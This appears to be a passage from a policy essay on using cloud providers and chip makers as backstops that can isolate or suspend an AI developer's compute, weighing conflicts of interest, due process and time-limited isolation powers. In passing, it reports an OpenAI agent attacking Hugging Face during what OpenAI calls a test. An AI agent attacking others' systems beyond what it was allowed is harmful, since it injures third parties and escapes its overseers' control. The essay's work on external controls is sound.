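A supplier that owns a stake in an AI developer has a reason to ignore problems there. If Microsoft suspended OpenAI, it would lose cloud revenue and its stake in OpenAI would fall in value. But a large shareholder may learn about a problem sooner than a supplier without a stake, and it would lose money if the developer caused a disaster. Which motive is stronger probably depends on timing, because the cost of a suspension is certain and immediate, while the disaster may never happen.

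Google's position is the most complicated because it rents compute to Anthropic, owns part of the company and competes with it through its Gemini models. An analyst could suspect Google of protecting Anthropic because of its investment, or of being too quick to suspend its service because of Gemini. If Gemini is the dangerous system, no separate cloud provider or chip designer can step in, because Google designs the chips, runs the cloud and trains the model. The nearest outside parties that could stop a model in use are the power company and the government. TSMC could refuse to make Google's next chips, but that would take many months to have an effect.

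Nvidia also signed the voluntary White House accord on advanced AI in September 2026, together with Google, OpenAI and other developers. The Associated Press reported that the signatories would police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments cover Nvidia's own conduct and would not require it to refuse chips to a signatory that broke its commitments. A government that wanted Nvidia to monitor its customers would have to ask for that separately.

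### A private company as judge

The case for using a supplier as a backstop is that the developer's own controls worked badly in July. The cloud provider is outside the developer's management and can act within minutes, and anyone who has only the developer's passwords cannot reach the provider's controls. A court order would take much longer, and a regulator may not have anyone on duty on a Sunday, which is when OpenAI received the alert of 19 July.

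The objection is that a few companies could then shut down a business, or a service that millions of people use, without a hearing. In July 2025, for example, Microsoft abruptly cut off email and other services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara had broken no Indian law. It complained that it had lost access to its own data and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff, but a company with fewer legal resources might have waited longer.

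The facts are also often unclear when a provider has to decide. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the American law against computer hacking. OpenAI describes the attack as the unintended result of a test. A cloud provider with an hour to decide could not determine whether the attack was intended, but an isolation order would only require it to establish that machines in its building were attacking someone else's.

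That suggests giving providers different powers for different lengths of time. A provider could isolate a cluster on its own judgement for, say, 24 hours if it had evidence of an attack or could not reach anyone at the developer. It would have to tell the developer and a regulator immediately and give its reasons in writing. To keep the cluster isolated for longer, or to suspend an account that serves the public, it would need the developer's consent or an order from a regulator or judge. A provider would be protected from lawsuits if it acted in good faith within these limits, but not if it used its powers against a competitor.

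The hardest part of such a law would be finding someone at the regulator who could understand a technical dispute within a day and would be willing to overrule either a cloud provider or a frontier developer. Without such a person, the order would lapse after 24 hours, and a developer that expected this would have little reason to cooperate.
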